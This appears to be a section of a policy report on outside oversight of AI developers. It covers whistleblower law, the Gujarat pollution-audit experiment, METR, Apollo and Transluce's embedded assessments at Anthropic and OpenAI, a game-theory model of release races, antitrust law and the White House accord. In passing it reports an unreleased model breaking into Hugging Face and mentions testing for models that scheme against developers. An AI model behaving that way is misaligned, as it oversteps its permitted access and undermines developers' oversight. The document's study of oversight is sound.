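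Trade secrecy is a stronger argument against public disclosure than against a private report. Under a 2016 federal law, an employee may give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. However, a researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law might not be covered. She can lower her risk by describing what the model did and leaving out how the company built it. A regulator that wants more detail can demand it from the company.

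The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2026) wants the federal bill to protect public disclosure when reporting elsewhere has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This proposal is close to the European rule and to what the "Right to Warn" letter requested, but it would leave a difficult judgement to one frightened employee. A workable version might protect someone who publishes the nature of the danger but not someone who publishes the model's code or instructions for making a nerve agent.

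### University staff and students

University researchers in the United States may have better federal protection than many AI company employees. As Gitau and colleagues note, the law that covers government contractors also covers people who work for organisations with federal grants. Nearly every large research university has such grants, so a laboratory technician could tell the funding agency's inspector general about a substantial and specific danger without naming a law that the university had broken. Federal rules on research misconduct also require universities to protect people who make honest accusations, but they define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, which leaves out experiments that are honest but dangerous.

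These protections often exclude students because many laws apply only to employees. A doctoral student paid as a research assistant may qualify, while one on a fellowship in the same laboratory may not. The proposed federal AI law would have the same problem, since it defines an employer as someone who pays for work. It might not cover state universities either, because courts do not usually read "person" in a federal law to include a state. The European directive, by contrast, covers volunteers and trainees.

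Legal protection also does little about the pressure that students fear most. A professor can write a lukewarm reference or lose interest in a thesis without dismissing anyone, and the motive would be hard to prove in court. Co-authors also risk being blamed for the work they report. The Karolinska Institute held one of the doctors responsible for misconduct in work he had helped to expose. A university could reduce both risks by letting students who report a danger change supervisors without losing funding, and by counting an early report in a co-author's favour.

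## Outside assessors and rules that bind every competitor

Even an organisation that listens to its whistleblowers has two problems it cannot solve alone. The people who check its work usually depend on it for money or access. An outside body can deal with this by choosing and paying the checkers itself. The organisation may also lose customers if it waits while its rivals go ahead, and solving that problem takes a rule or an agreement that covers the rivals too.

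### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence about assessors who depend on the companies they assess comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit with its pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm.

Under the rules' safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

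In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file this kind of audit. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
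|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Second check | Very little | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

The engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The share of false reports was 23 percentage points, or 80%, lower under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

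Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

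The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Surprise checks would do little to stop an auditor from building a reputation for leniency if plants still chose their auditors. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

The second check is the hardest part to copy in AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the measurement, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether an assessor was right to call a model safe. The other changes are easier because they concern only who appoints the assessor and where the money comes from.

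### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive such access.

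Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto publication. For an assessment published in November, METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

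Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits these criteria less well. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic conceded that the money should come from a shared pool or a government, but said neither source existed yet. The researchers paid the auditors in Gujarat from a shared pool.

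METR's critics doubt that refusing payment is enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not one, because METR has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that some of those staff also use the research centre where it works. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. These objections to the arrangement are fair, but they do not show that METR has been lenient. Whether METR publishes conclusions that are unwelcome to Anthropic would be better evidence.

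### What METR found in November

METR published such a conclusion on November 5. Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that AI was greatly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR could read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

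In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so the public report had understated how close Anthropic was to its own limit. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was true of that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

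METR also made a new estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its benchmark analysis gave 1.9, or 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

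Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that they included an analysis of what might slow further progress.

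Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help a less careful rival do the same. METR could also state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But the public still has to take METR's word for the conclusions, because nobody rechecks its work the way engineers in Gujarat repeated the measurements. A second assessor who saw the unredacted evidence could provide that check without publishing anything.

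Such heavy redaction is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. An outside review may also lead to changes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, and METR expected the company to update the public version.

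### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

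Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in detail, which allows a comparison with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free computing power |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models and selected records, for six weeks |
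| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it |
| Delay | METR published a week after its eleven-week visit | OpenAI receives the report before publication |
| Right to publish | No company veto | Transluce controls the text, but may publish nothing on internal-only models |

In both arrangements the company picked its own assessor, unlike in Gujarat's new system, though both avoid direct payment. The largest difference is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found another unreleased model behaving like the one that broke into Hugging Face, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee but not the public. The committee will receive the full report and can halt a release, but this protects the public only if the committee acts.

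Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps office rumours out of the report. But an engineer's private warning could also stay unpublished if OpenAI declined to confirm it, though Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined.

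METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside assessment. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

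### Short tests and the need for goodwill

Even unpaid assessors depend on the companies for access to their models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers often have to share one connection with a usage limit, so they cannot finish large tests before release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

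Outside assessors are less short of time when they work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Assessors who watch training can look for such problems before anyone sets a launch date.

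Working inside a company can make an assessor more dependent on it, because the assessor has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Transluce's first visit to OpenAI began in early December, and they plan a longer one in early 2027 but have not settled its terms. Transluce may therefore have to criticise OpenAI while negotiating with it over the next visit. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI refused, which makes a refusal more embarrassing. A law requiring companies to admit assessors would protect Transluce better, because OpenAI could not respond to a harsh report by ending the visits.

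### A game between two companies

A company with perfect assessors could still release too early if it feared that a rival would release first. Suppose companies A and B have each built a powerful model that needs more safety work. The table shows what each would earn per month, in millions of dollars, after paying for any accidents.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 60, B: 60 | A: 0, B: 80 |
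| A releases | A: 80, B: 0 | A: 20, B: 20 |

If both wait, they earn $60 million each from their older models. If both release, a price war and the cost of accidents leave them with $20 million each. Both companies would prefer that both wait than that both release. But if B waits, A earns $80 million by releasing and $60 million by waiting, and if B releases, A earns $20 million by releasing and nothing by waiting. A does better by releasing in either case. The same is true of B, so both release and earn $20 million each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

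A penalty can change the result. If a regulator charged $30 million for each month of early release, A would earn $50 million by releasing while B waited, and would lose $10 million if both released. Waiting would then be the better choice whatever B did. The penalty has to be larger if the regulator might miss a violation, such as a skipped safety test. If the regulator caught only one violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million a month to have the same effect. California's SB 53, with its maximum fine of $1 million per violation, would not change either company's choice.

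A and B could also agree to wait and let assessors check that both were doing so. Suppose the pause has ten months left and A secretly breaks the agreement. If the assessors discover this after a month and B then releases too, A earns $80 million in the first month and $20 million in each of the other nine, or $260 million in total. It would have earned $600 million by keeping its promise. But if nobody noticed for seven months, A would earn $620 million, more than it would by waiting. Quick detection can therefore give both companies a reason to keep the agreement, even without a fine. If the pause had a fixed end, cheating would still pay in the last month because B would have no time to respond. The companies should therefore end the pause when a safety test succeeds, not on a set date.

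Real companies may be less tempted to cheat than A and B. If customers would leave a company that caused an accident, releasing alone might bring in only $50 million, and each company would prefer to wait as long as it was sure the other would too. A company can sometimes even wait alone for a short time, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

### The July 2026 call for a slowdown

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The petition urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

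The signatories were asking for rules that would bind every competitor, not for their own employers to wait, which made the petition easier for executives to support. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. His support is useful because a government is more likely to adopt a rule that the companies say they want. But it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept, since the company gives up nothing by backing a rule that does not yet exist. Support for a specific rule that would have delayed one of OpenAI's own products would be stronger evidence.

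### Competition law

The companies could try to agree on a slowdown themselves, but doing so might break the law. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, fix prices or divide up a market. A joint promise to delay new models limits output, even if the motive is safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating, even where their fears are unfounded.

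The law exists to protect customers. In the example, A and B each earn three times as much when both wait as when both release, partly because they avoid a price war. Their customers would pay more for older models, and some would go without a useful new one. An honest safety pause and a cartel could look alike from outside. Regulators could tell them apart more easily if the companies disclosed the danger that triggered the pause and let someone else decide when to end it.

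Some kinds of cooperation carry less risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and several large developers share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Felstead's list of possible forms of cooperation goes further and includes an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold.

In joint guidelines that were in effect until 2024, US antitrust agencies recognised that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead suggests that Congress protect such cooperation through a law modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing, or that regulators issue new guidance. If the government ordered every developer to wait, antitrust law would be much less of an obstacle, because companies that obey the same order have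 not made an agreement with each other.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's October announcement, one commitment is to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

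Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord makes it a little easier for each company to be careful, because it can see that its main American rivals have made the same promise. Anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor, but it is much harder to check whether the auditor is any good. Companies will hire their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and they will do so a month before the standards for internal controls are due. When Accenture's appointment became public in September, there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

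OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, though he also thinks the assessments fall short of what Altman promised. If he is right on both points, a company can satisfy the accord while deciding for itself how much its assessors see. Unlike a law, the accord also lets a company that falls behind on safety withdraw its promise.

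### The case against common rules

A rule that delays every dangerous model would also delay some safe and useful ones, and competitors could not offer substitutes because they would have to wait too. The economic cost could be large, since Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. This is a good reason to design a slowdown carefully and announce it early, but it is not evidence that the models are safe. A government that dropped a safety rule only to protect share prices would be giving in to the same kind of financial pressure as a dean who fears losing a donor.

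Large companies may also shape the rules to keep out small ones. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their arrangement over five years. For Anthropic this would be about $200 million a year, roughly 0.3% of its revenue at its late-2026 rate. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could not afford anything similar. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does for some of its requirements, but small companies can also build dangerous models. A shared pool that charged each developer according to its revenue would reduce the burden on start-ups without exempting them from the checks.

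Rules that bind every competitor can also fail while appearing to work. Gujarat's old audit system applied to every plant with high pollution potential, and the regulator could close a plant that did not file an audit report. The plants filed, but many of the reports were false. The regulator concluded that the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. A rule for AI companies could fail in the same way if it required an audit but let each company choose a lenient auditor.

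Foreign rivals are the hardest problem, because a US rule cannot bind them. Suppose a third company, C, operates in China. If a US penalty makes A and B wait while C releases, A and B could both lose their customers to C, which is worse for them than if all three had released. If C is a year behind, a three-month pause would do A and B little harm, but if C is three months behind, the pause could use up their whole lead. American companies and policymakers fear the second case, and Axios reported that Chinese models with downloadable weights were closing the gap.

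This is why the July petition asked for an international framework. Such a framework would need assessors whom both governments trusted to work inside companies in both countries, but each government would worry that the other's assessors were spies. C also could not recall downloadable models if an assessor later found a danger.
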